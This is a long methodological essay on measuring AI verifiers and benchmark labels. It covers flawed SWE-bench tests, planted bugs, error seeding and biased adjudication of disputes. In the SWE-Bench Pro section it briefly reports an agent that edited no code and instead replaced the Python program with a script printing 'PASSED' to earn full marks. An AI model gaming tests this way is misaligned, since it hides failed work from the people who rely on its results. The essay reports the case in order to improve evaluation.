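In 2024, three engineers reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later review of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

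In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced a particular way of writing the solution. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description reports a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

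OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, would still be flawed, although three engineers had approved each one.

In SWE-Gym, which had no such screening, Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged. Two models searched the tests for requirements that a programmer could not have inferred from the issue or the existing code. For each requirement the models flagged, an agent wrote a reasonable alternative fix, and the task counted as flawed only if the tests rejected that fix. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the flagged requirements without knowing the verdicts, and both agreed on 33.

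The flaws were concentrated in tasks that models fail. In a sample of the original tasks, 74% of those that a small model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, a flaw the researchers could not repair by clarifying the description. Among the tasks it sometimes solved, 20% had such a test. In one repaired task, adding one sentence to the description raised the model's successes from none to seven out of eight.

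This pattern makes the label "wrong" less trustworthy as coding models improve, because real errors become rarer while the unfair tests remain. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, so it failed about four. If two of those four patches were in fact correct, a perfect verifier scored on that model's patches would have an apparent recall of errors of 50%.

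The project took 23 engineers 404 hours. In 141 tasks, the main defect was a requirement missing from the description. In 247, it was in the machinery that runs the tests or the environment they run in. In one task, missing software made the system skip a test and record a failure regardless of the patch. The original setup also gave full marks to an agent that edited no source code but replaced the Python program with a script that printed "PASSED".

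When engineers clarified a description, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch had to solve the task from the new text. The edit was kept only if that solution passed the tests. This is a good check for unstated requirements, but it gives no evidence that wrong solutions fail the tests.

People who review tests seem to notice weak ones less often than unfair ones. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro is broken. Its human reviewers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, and its agent-assisted review did so in 4.1%. Dan and colleagues put 4.7% of tasks in that category. Yet Yao and colleagues rejected 219 patches on the same benchmark, with at most two per task, so the patches must come from at least 110 tasks, or 15%. The reviews sorted tasks by their main problem, which explains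 some of the gap. It is also easier to object to an unfair test than to notice that a test is missing.

### What maintainers reject

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three software projects to review patches for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide what goes into a project. The four judged 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have accepted only 68% of the human patches.

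Allowing for that inconsistency, METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing AI patches. Some of the rejected patches failed to solve the issue or broke other code, but others worked and only had poor style or ignored the project's standards. A verifier that judges only whether code works should accept the patches that worked.

The study also includes 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch among them for only one issue. In this small sample, a patch that failed the tests was nearly always invalid, in contrast to OpenAI's audit. The two results are compatible because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a strong model repeatedly failed, while the weaker models in METR's sample made many real mistakes.

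### What tests cannot label

A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not where. Liu and colleagues found 18 defective reference solutions in HumanEval. One of them, which checks whether dates are valid, rejects 31 December 1999. Two of its lines lack the same pair of brackets, but only the line about 30-day months causes this failure. The test result can't be used to score whether a verifier names the right line. The lines changed in the reference patch would also be an unreliable guide to the bug's location, because programmers can often fix a bug in more than one place.

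A patch can be wrong because it leaves something out, even if every line in it is correct. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch for the web framework Django that corrects how one function escapes special characters but omits a matching change to `urlize()`, which turns web addresses into links. The tests check only the first function, so the patch passes. A benchmark would need a convention for where to mark such an error, as it would for a proof that leaves out a case.

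Security is hard to test because an attacker chooses the inputs. McAleese and colleagues show a function that should open only files inside the folder `/safedir`. The function checks whether the file's full path starts with `/safedir`. Tests with one file in `/safedir` and another in `/etc` would both pass, but the function would also open files in a folder called `/safedir-old`. Someone who thinks of this attack can easily write a test for it, but passing that test doesn't show that the function is safe from attacks nobody thought of.

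Unstated intent can lead to either kind of wrong label. The original request behind `n_lists` asked for a "list of n lists" without saying that the lists should be separate. Almost any programmer would want separate lists, so a benchmark that doesn't test for this accepts a bug. But the request doesn't literally include that requirement, so someone could object that testing for it is unfair.

### When a model writes the tests

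Writing tests by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have models write them, but the models often get the expected results wrong. In *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025), reference solutions passed between 60% and 73% of model-written tests, depending on the model and benchmark. Of 100 invalid tests in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), 28 expected behaviour that the task had not requested. The model in Yu and colleagues' study could see the reference patch, but for 53 of the 500 tasks it still wrote tests that depended on incidental details of that patch. The researchers found and corrected these tests by hand.

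A wrong test is harder to notice if the test author and the verifier misread the task in the same way. Suppose a task says to remove the duplicated numbers from a list, and the task's author wants [1, 2, 2, 3] to become [1, 3]. A model might assume that one copy of each number should stay and write a test that expects [1, 2, 3]. A correct program then fails. If a verifier built on the same model makes the same assumption and flags the program, it gets credit for finding an error, while a verifier that understood the task loses a point. This is the same shared-error problem that occurs with human graders, except that a model now supplies the wrong label.

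A model's tests are more likely to agree with faulty code if the model sees the code first. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou (2026) found that tests a model writes after producing faulty code tend to repeat the fault. These tests detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than tests the model wrote independently.

*Consistency Meets Verification* proposes discarding tests that disagree with independently generated code. This removes many isolated mistakes, but it would keep tests that share a misreading with the code. Giving the model a clear description of the intended behaviour helps somewhat, but *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) concludes that even then people have to check the expected results.

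### Fuzzing, properties and trusted implementations

Fuzzing replaces hand-picked inputs with many automatically generated ones, often by randomly altering existing inputs. This helps when the original inputs were too simple. In one HumanEval task, the program must return the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution put the result into a set, which doesn't preserve order, but the elements happened to stay in order on the original tests. An altered input, [6, 8, 1] for both lists, exposed the mistake. On its own, however, fuzzing detects little more than crashes and endless loops, because nobody has specified the correct output for each new input.

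A property-based test checks outputs against a general rule instead of individual answers. For the common-elements task, one such rule is that the output must be in ascending order. For `n_lists`, a rule could be that adding an item to one list leaves the others empty. The faulty version breaks this rule for every n above 1. Such a test needs no reference solution, but its author has to think of the rule, and a program can satisfy every stated rule and still be wrong.

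If a trusted implementation exists, it can provide the expected output for any input. Liu and colleagues combined this approach with fuzzing, but first had to reimplement the reference solutions because those for 11% of the problems were defective. Comparing outputs can also penalise harmless differences. Most of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected behaved differently from the reference but were not certain to be wrong. Comparing the return values of the two versions of `n_lists` would never reveal the bug, however many inputs the fuzzer tried.

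Yao and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using the task description to determine what to test and the reference solution to confirm the expected result. Similarly, when a verifier flags code that passed the original tests, a benchmark could require the verifier to supply a new test that the reference solution passes and the flagged code fails. Anyone could rerun that test without trusting the verifier, and for `n_lists`, two lines of code would show that an apparent false alarm was a real bug. Someone would still have to decide whether the task requires the tested behaviour, and a correct warning about an insecure design or unreadable code might have no such test to support it.

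## Can deliberately planted errors supply the correct labels?

Another way to get a correct label is to create the error. Someone takes a piece of work that seems sound, makes one step wrong, and records where and how they changed it as the reference label. A verifier that finds the planted error gets credit even if every human reviewer misses it. People and verifiers can also review the same altered work under the same scoring rule, so the comparison doesn't assume that the people are right.

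The original text, without the planted error, also serves as a control. If a verifier reviews the two versions separately, its recall and false-alarm rate can be measured on nearly identical text.

### How OpenAI planted bugs

OpenAI used this method in 2024 to compare language models with paid code reviewers. The `n_lists` bug comes from that project, in which McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code.

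1. A contractor took a programming question with ChatGPT's answer and edited the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor described the bug as if they had caught it in code review.
3. The contractor checked that a language-model critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. If the critic found it too easily, the contractor tried a trickier one.
4. Contractors rated critiques of the altered code, including whether each one pointed out the bug described in step 2. In the evaluations, they didn't know whether a person or a model had written a critique.

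The researchers did not strictly enforce the one-in-three rule, but they found it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They also trained models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests the edits left no obvious trace.

The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each item. They could run the code and consult manuals. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. CriticGPT had been trained on bugs inserted the same way, but ChatGPT had not, so that training can't explain the whole gap.

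McAleese and colleagues say the reviewers had lower recall mainly because they made fewer comments. Some reviewers also lacked knowledge of particular libraries, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers thought some people could surely beat the models, so the result concerns typical contractors, not the best available experts.

### Results on natural bugs

The researchers also tested the models on bugs that ChatGPT had introduced itself. These came from answers that a contractor had rated poorly, citing a clear problem.

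| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs that a person had detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty for human reviewers | Harder | Easier |
| Average severity | Higher | Lower |
| How often raters preferred a model's critique to a person's | More than 80% | 62.8% (CriticGPT) |

The models' advantage was smaller on natural bugs, but this doesn't show how they would do on natural bugs in general. A person had already caught every bug in that set, so it excludes bugs that people miss, which are the most relevant to whether a verifier has overtaken people. Preference is also an indirect measure, because raters considered a critique's style and usefulness as well as whether it found the bug.

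Training on inserted bugs also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs. A verifier trained and tested on the same kind of planted error could therefore score well while getting worse at finding other kinds.

The models also reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques with more claims tended to catch more of the inserted bugs but also to contain more false claims, so a score based only on inserted bugs would reward listing many suspected bugs. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the rate of nonexistent bugs fell but stayed above the rate for people working alone.

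In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

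The difference suggests that CriticGPT found many errors the first contractor had missed, but the two percentages aren't directly comparable. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and those were probably worse than average. A contractor who reads a confident critique may also accept a false claim. These errors had no planted label or other independent check, so they were confirmed only by people who had seen the model's argument.

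An early GPT-4-sized critic was good at finding inserted bugs, but its critiques did not significantly help contractors with difficult natural errors. The contractors saw two solutions to a competition programming problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that had passed its tests, without running any code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find such hard pairs but generated only one critique per solution, so more computation might have helped.

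### When a model plants the errors

Planting errors by hand is slow, and later benchmarks have mostly used models. For *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions from PRM800K to include mistakes. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged more than 92% of the changes correct and reasonable.

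People did better than models this time. Three volunteers with bachelor's degrees or equivalent qualifications scored 83.8 on a sample of 450 items, while the best models of early 2025 scored 68.8 on a combined measure of accuracy. Those models are now old, and neither this result nor OpenAI's opposite one is much evidence about today's verifiers. Together they show that planted errors can reveal an advantage for either people or models.

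An example from Song and colleagues shows how a planted label can be wrong. The problem is to compute x = (1 + cos π/8)(1 + cos 3π/8)(1 + cos 5π/8)(1 + cos 7π/8), which equals 1/8. The first seven steps correctly reduce the product to sin²(π/8) · sin²(3π/8). GPT-4o then inserted a detour.

| Step | What it asserts | Label | Result of checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The formula for a sum of sines will help | Wrong | Unhelpful, since the problem needs a product |
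| 9 | sin a + sin b = 2 sin((a + b)/2) cos((a − b)/2) | Wrong | True |
| 10–11 | The same formula applied to π/8 and 3π/8 | Wrong | True |
| 12 | The result is 2 · 1 · √2/2 | Wrong | False, since the sum is about 1.31 and not 1.41 |
| 13 | This equals √2 | Wrong | Correct arithmetic on a wrong value |
| 14 | The detour doesn't help with the product | Wrong | True |
| 15 | So x = 1/8 | Wrong | True, but the solution hasn't justified it |
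| 16 | "The mistake" did not change x | Correct | Refers openly to the planted error |

A verifier that passes steps 9, 10, 11 and 14 is right each time but loses credit for all four. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking passed three of them, but it also passed step 12, which is false. Its score doesn't distinguish that real miss from the three correct passes. Step 16 creates a different problem, because a verifier could learn that solutions mentioning a mistake tend to contain a planted one. A single example can't show how common such defects are, but "more than 92%" would allow several hundred bad items in the full benchmark.

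*Hard2Verify* raises a broader objection to PRMBench, that injected errors may not resemble the ones models make naturally. It therefore uses natural errors, but this makes its labels depend on human graders again.

### Checking whether the planted errors are real

The best check of planted labels comes from a simpler setting. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents examples of what an existing scientific program does and asked them to write a program that behaves the same way. The verifier was a conventional program that compared the two programs' outputs and ignored harmless formatting differences.

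To test this verifier, Li and colleagues altered correct outputs in ways that should or should not matter. For instance, listing the faces of a 3D shape in a different order is harmless, but deleting some is not. The verifier rejected all the obvious errors they tried first. Because such errors could make it look too reliable, they planted subtler ones and used the results to adjust it. They then froze the verifier and ran 1,200 trials on 100 new tasks. It accepted 3 of 800 outputs labelled invalid and rejected 6 of 400 labelled valid.

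Two of the three accepted outputs differed from the original by one unit and were within the stated tolerance, so they may not have been errors. To check the labels, two annotators judged 200 of the outputs without seeing the labels. They agreed on 96%. After resolving their differences, they upheld 196 of the 200 labels, including 14 of the 16 for tasks the researchers had marked in advance as high-risk.

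Errors in written arguments are harder to validate than changed numbers. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 plant errors that undermine the main claims of machine-learning papers. Human judges accepted as valid 53 of 59 errors by Gemini and 57 of 59 by GPT-5. The rest merely restated an assumption or pointed to a limitation the paper already had.

For code, researchers can often measure whether a planted bug does any harm. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which inserts bugs into machine-learning code, records whether each change causes a fault, has no effect or improves the result. Such measurements identify harmless bugs only if they cover the behaviour that the bugs affect.

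Even a few harmless "errors" can badly distort the score of a strong verifier. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested language models on Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. Of 120 supposedly faulty designs, 6 turned out to be equivalent to the correct version and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulator. Those 6 designs accounted for half the bugs the models had seemed to miss. Nobody had planted these faults, but a harmless planted error would have the same effect.

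### Do artificial faults predict the detection of real ones?

Software engineers have long used planted faults in mutation testing. A tool makes many small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and the engineers count how many of these changes, called mutants, their tests detect. The count is a useful guide only if tests that detect mutants also tend to detect real faults.

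Mahmud asked the same question about verifiers. For each of 42 circuit designs, Mahmud had a correct version, a version with one planted change, and a faulty version that a language model wrote while trying to produce a correct one. Twelve models reviewed each version separately, which gave 504 verdicts on each type.

| | Planted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs missed | 9 of 504 (1.8%) | 28 of 504 (5.6%) |
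| Bugs flagged | 98.2% | 94.4% |
| Correct designs flagged as faulty | 21% | 22% |

The false-alarm rates were nearly equal because the correct designs were the same. But the models missed three times as many natural bugs as planted ones, and ten of the twelve missed more natural ones. Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator stands out, while a natural bug is part of code that a model wrote to look right.

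Surrounding text can also expose a planted error. If someone changes one line of a calculation but not the lines after it, the later lines no longer follow, and a verifier can notice the inconsistency without understanding the subject. An author who makes a natural mistake usually carries the wrong result forward. Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by letting the model that planted the errors edit several passages of a paper to keep them consistent.

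Planted errors may also favour verifiers that are good at finding local slips. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find in whole projects with the bugs that maintainers fix. The agents found disproportionately many local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. The maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs, or errors in the parts that other programs call. A benchmark of swapped operators would mostly contain the kind of bug that models already find well.

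Planted errors are not always easy to find, however. *Benchmarking Fine-Grained Error Detection in Multimodal Reasoning* covers nine error types in problems that combine text with other media, and even the strongest reward models identified errors with only about 30% accuracy. But a difficult error isn't necessarily realistic, since it can be hard to find because it is strange.

One remedy is to study natural errors and imitate them. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) did this for multiplication. The researchers took natural errors by three models and generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point in each calculation. Between 95% and 99% of the natural errors appeared at least once among the artificial ones. Training on the artificial errors still did not teach the models to correct their own mistakes. This result is about training,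 not scoring, but it shows that even a close match between artificial and natural errors may not be enough. A close match would also be much harder for proofs, because proofs can go wrong in many more ways than multiplication.

Templates for planting errors affect which types of error appear. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) used symbolic rules to corrupt reasoning steps, and the rules produced some types of error much more often than others. The paper adjusted the mix in its 20,000 training examples but deliberately left it uneven. One advantage of its method over labels from Lean is that it can plant a step whose conclusion is true but whose reasoning is invalid, which Lean cannot refute.

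Whether or not an error was planted, scoring should require the verifier to identify the fault correctly as well as answer "faulty". Mahmud audited 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% cited the real defect. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Planted errors make such an audit easier because whoever planted them has already written down the right explanation.

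### Choosing errors that a critic misses

People who plant errors often discard the ones a model finds easily, which lowers that model's score relative to everyone else's. Suppose a critic has a 90% chance of finding each bug in one half of the planted set and a 30% chance for each bug in the other half, so its average recall is 60%. A human reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each bug in either half. The people planting the bugs then apply OpenAI's rule, keeping a bug only if the critic misses it at least once in three independent attempts.

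| | Bugs the critic finds 90% of the time | Bugs the critic finds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the critic finds the bug all three times | 0.9³ = 72.9% | 0.3³ = 2.7% |
| Share of bugs kept | 27.1% | 97.3% |

On the bugs that remain, the critic's recall falls to about 43% while the human reviewer's stays at 60%, so two equally good reviewers appear to differ by 17 percentage points.

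In OpenAI's study, this bias worked against the models, which makes their lead over people more convincing. It is a bigger problem when comparing ChatGPT with CriticGPT, because contractors had screened much of the data against ChatGPT and much of the rest against an early CriticGPT. A new critic gets an unfair advantage if it misses different bugs than the screening model does.

Xi and colleagues filtered their planted errors more strictly. After applying other filters, they had Gemini and GPT-5, the two models that planted the errors, each search for its own. They discarded the errors that were found, which were 47% of Gemini's and 53% of GPT-5's. They also excluded each model's results on its own errors when they fitted their ranking.

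The published scores suggest that this filter may not have disadvantaged the planting model much more than other models. GPT-5 found 44.0% of Gemini's surviving errors and 30.9% of its own. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1, which had no part in the filtering, found 39.3% of Gemini's and 28.3% of GPT-5's, so GPT-5's errors seem to have been harder for both models. But GPT-5 may also have been better at recognising its own style of error, which could have offset the filter's effect.

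### Errors that nobody planted

Someone who plants an error in a text knows about that error but not about any others the text contains. If a verifier reports one of the others, the scoring counts that correct report as a false alarm. Xi and colleagues tried to reduce this risk by using papers that had passed peer review, though they acknowledge that reviewed papers still contain errors. Because they let each verifier list only ten passages, reporting a real but unplanted error could also push the planted one off the list.

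Such errors may be common. In *PROBE*, the best coding agent found only 20.8% of the bugs in the reference set, and precision was low. But a panel of language models judged most of the agents' findings to be real bugs, including ones that the maintainers had not fixed. The panel could share the agents' mistakes, but if it was even roughly right, a large share of the apparent false alarms were real bugs missing from the reference set.

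Planting errors in proofs that Lean has accepted would remove this problem, provided the formal versions are faithful. But the planted errors may still be unnatural or harmless, and they may be harder for some verifiers than for others.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many natural errors a text contains. Suppose someone plants 50 errors in a collection of solutions. A verifier finds 40 of them and reports 24 other errors, which experts confirm. Without that confirmation, all 24 would count as false alarms, and the verifier's measured precision would be 40/64, or 62.5%.

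The verifier found 40 of the 50 planted errors, a recall of 80%. If natural errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the 24 confirmed natural errors are 80% of the total, which is about 24/0.8 = 30. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The method is called error seeding and is related to capture–recapture, which compares two separate searches.

| Ease of finding natural errors, relative to planted ones | Recall on natural errors | Estimated natural errors | Still undetected |
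|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 30 | 6 |
| Three-quarters | 60% | 40 | 16 |
| Half | 40% | 60 | 36 |

With 50 planted errors, chance alone leaves recall on them uncertain between about 67% and 89%, which puts the estimate between 27 and 36. Planting more would narrow that range, but the estimate would still double if natural errors were half as likely to be found as planted ones.

Mahmud's measurements can't be applied to this example with any confidence. The models' recall on natural bugs was 96% of their recall on planted ones. If that ratio held here, the verifier would find 77% of natural errors, and the total would be about 31. But the models also missed 3.1 times as many natural bugs as planted ones. If that ratio held instead, the verifier would miss 62% of natural errors, and the total would be about 64.

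It would be better to measure how much easier planted errors are to find by comparing a verifier's recall on planted and human errors in the same kind of text. *Tricky²* (2026) provides suitable material for code, because it used models to add one new bug to programs that already contained human ones. But somebody has already found the human bugs in such a collection. Bugs that nobody has found are probably harder, so the comparison is likely to underestimate how much easier planted bugs are.

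## Can experts settle the cases where verifier and graders disagree?

If a verifier reports an error that nobody planted and no grader marked, someone has to check whether the error is real. Researchers usually do this by adjudication, in which an expert reads the verifier's objection, takes a second, more careful look at the step, and decides whether the verifier or the graders were right.

### Confirming an error and finding one

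Adjudication can work because confirming an error is often easier than finding it. Someone reading the cosine solution from ProcessBench has to examine five steps without knowing whether any is wrong, while someone told to try θ = 30° in step 2 can check that step in a few seconds.

Some disputes are just as easy to settle in the other direction. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHYBench, a set of physics problems. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the reference answer was √6P/18, and the benchmark's automatic grader gave the model no credit. The two answers are equal, since multiplying the top and bottom of the first by √6 gives the second.

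People can therefore measure a verifier's precision even if their own recall is much lower than the verifier's. Suppose a verifier flags 100 steps that graders had passed, and experts correctly find that 85 of them are real errors. The verifier's precision on those flags is 85%, even if the same experts would have found only 30 of those errors on their own.

Experts sometimes confirm that a model was right and they were wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a checkable answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, but the researchers at first marked several of these answers wrong. When consulted, the physicists who had supplied those problems found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution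 in every case.

Astra was solving problems here rather than verifying other people's work, but the scoring problem is the same. The rulings are fairly strong evidence because the experts were admitting mistakes in their own calculations, and numerical answers leave little room for taste.

### Objections that are hard to check

Objections that something is missing are harder to check. A reader can confirm that a paper contains a false equation by looking at that equation, but has to search the whole paper to confirm that it never tests a certain model.

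*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in peer review, using 9,267 comments on 217 scientific papers. One reviewer complained that a method had been tested only on Gopher, a model that was not publicly available, but the paper's appendix included results from a public model. GPT-5.5 rated how likely each comment was to be correct, given the full paper. It rated a true comment above a false one only 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing.

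Long proofs create the same difficulty. An objection that the author never showed that a series converges may sound convincing, even though a lemma ten pages earlier proves that it does. If the expert misses the lemma, the verifier gets credit for finding an error that doesn't exist.

Adjudication is much better at measuring precision than recall, because an expert can check a specific claimed error, but a verdict of "no error" gives them nothing specific to check. If the graders flagged a step that the verifier passed, the expert can at least examine the graders' objection. If both passed it, the expert has to look for an error unaided, with the same risk of missing it as the graders had.

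Experts don't always side with the model. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), a study of the ImageNet photograph collection, describes difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with human annotators. When the annotators reconsidered, they accepted or incorporated the model's answer in about half the cases and rejected it in the rest.

### What happens if experts review only the disputes

Reviewing only the disputed items seems efficient, since experts' time is expensive. Medical researchers call this discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution.

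1. Run the new test and the imperfect reference on everyone.
2. Where the two disagree, use a third test, called the resolver.
3. Replace the reference result with the resolver's result in those cases, and leave all the others unchanged.
4. Score the new test against the revised results.

In its statistical guidance, the FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advises against the last two steps. Taking those steps means assuming, without evidence, that the two tests are right whenever they agree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, likewise reports that discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased.

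Verifier B copies most of the graders' mistakes. Suppose a flawless expert reviews every step on which B and the graders disagree.

| Graders | Verifier B | Steps | Real errors among them | Does the expert review them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 180 | 144 | No |
| Flag | Pass | 20 | 16 | Yes |
| Pass | Flag | 0 | 0 | There are none |
| Pass | Pass | 800 | 40 | No |

The expert reviews the 20 disputed steps, upholds the graders on 16 and changes the other 4 labels from "wrong" to "correct". The revised labels mark 196 steps as wrong, and B flagged 180 of them, so its apparent recall rises from 90% to 92%. Its true recall is 72%. The expert never examines the 40 errors that B and the graders both missed, or the 36 sound steps that both flagged. B's false-alarm rate therefore still appears to be 0%, but is actually 4.5%.

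The review can only raise B's agreement with the labels, because every disputed label differs from B's verdict and any change makes it match. The FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve apparent agreement. Settling B's 20 disputes by coin flips would change about 10 labels and raise B's apparent accuracy from 98% to 99%, while the flawless expert raises it only to 98.4%.

The revised scores can be more accurate than the original ones. For verifier A, which is perfect, the expert would review 80 disputes, correct all 80 labels and get the true score of 100%. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, note that either set of scores may be closer to the truth, depending on where the reference is wrong. But someone who saw only the revised recalls, 100% for A and 92% for B, could not tell that the first is exact and the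 second is 20 points too high.

### What the disputes can establish

The disputed steps can still show whether the verifier or the graders made more mistakes on this set. Where the two agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those steps don't affect the difference in their mistake counts. The expert sided with the graders in 16 of B's disputes and with B in 4, so B made 12 more mistakes than the graders. This matches the true totals of 92 for B and 80 for the graders. The expert sided with A in all 80 of its disputes, so A made 80 fewer mistakes than the graders.

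This comparison may be the most useful result of adjudication, because it can show that a verifier has become more accurate than its graders even when nobody knows either one's true score. It requires the expert's rulings to be correct, and it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, although the expert can count them separately. The FDA accepts that a reliable resolver can show which test is right more often, but warns that the relative size of the gap remains unknown.

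In a recent and similarly cautious medical study, *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, researchers ran a third test on the 86 results where a new test for respiratory infections and an established one disagreed. The third test agreed with the new one 55 times and with the established one 31 times. The researchers reported these counts but did not change the original results, because the third test was also fallible and they had used it only where the first two disagreed.

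### Disputed answers in physics benchmarks

In a large review of mainly disputed cases, Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to check questions from six benchmarks. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists saw only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. In the three benchmarks that drew on public sources, the physicists blamed the benchmark or its grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other 4.

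On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, another of the four, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all 86 removed questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%. Removing defective questions is reasonable, but nobody looked for defects in the questions the model had apparently answered correctly.

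The resulting bias is probably smaller than it was for verifier B. Separate mistakes in a calculation rarely produce the same wrong formula, so a model's answer seldom matches a wrong answer key by chance, whereas two mistaken yes-or-no verdicts on the same step always match. A model's answer could still match a wrong key if the model and whoever wrote the key relied on the same faulty source. Some contributors to *TheoPhysEval* also used AI tools to solve their own problems, which could introduce errors that a model shares.

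CritPt, a benchmark of advanced physics questions, provides a better check. The official solutions were unavailable, so Ansari and colleagues had experts solve 56 of its 70 questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against the experts' solutions before anyone changed a question, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70. The two scores come from different question sets and grading procedures, but the increase doesn't depend on reviewing only the answers marked wrong.

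### Reviewing some of the agreements too

Hawkins and colleagues recommend reviewing a random sample of the items on which the verifier and graders agree as well. The verdicts divide the items into four groups: flagged by both, flagged only by the verifier, flagged only by the graders, and passed by both. Experts review a sample from each group to find the share of items with real errors, then multiply that share by the group's size to estimate how many such items the group contains.

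In the researchers' invented medical example, a new test has a recall of 90% when scored against an imperfect reference. Retesting 200 specimens from each of the four groups with a perfect resolver gives an estimate of 95.6%. Correcting all the disputed results and no others would have given 98.6%. The estimate from these 800 retests is as precise as one from about 1,450 retests of ungrouped specimens.

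For verifier B, the expert might review all 20 disputed steps, 60 of the 180 that both flagged, and 200 of the 800 that both passed. On average, 48 of the 60 and 10 of the 200 would contain real errors. Scaling up gives 144 errors that both caught and 40 that both missed, so B's estimated recall is 144/(144 + 16 + 40), or 72%. The expert reviews 280 steps instead of 1,000, but the estimate of shared misses is scaled up from only about 10 errors. Chance alone could put the number of shared misses anywhere from about 24 to 66, and B's recall anywhere from about 64% to 78%.

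A bigger problem is that the expert has to find those 10 errors without an objection to show where they are. An expert who found only half of them would estimate 20 shared misses instead of 40, and put B's recall at 80%. Sampling agreed items removes the bias of discrepant analysis only if the expert is good at finding errors that the graders missed.

Researchers can make that task easier by giving experts more time, having several of them work separately, or showing them objections from other verifiers. They can also plant errors in some of the items on which the verifier and graders agree to estimate how many errors the experts miss, although planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

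### Correction or persuasion?

An expert who reads a verifier's argument may recognise a real error or simply yield to a confident explanation. Rosset and colleagues collected evidence on this in 2026 while testing their Universal Verifier, which judges whether an AI agent completed a task on the web. At least two outside annotators judged each of 106 records of such tasks. They first saw the task, the scoring criteria and the agent's actions, but not the verifier's verdict. They then saw its verdict and scores, and said whether they agreed.

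| | Before seeing the verdict | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa between verifier and annotators, on whether the task succeeded | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Share of the annotators' "successes" that the verifier rejected | 62% | 35% |
| How often two annotators agreed with each other | 79.6% | 82.5% |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

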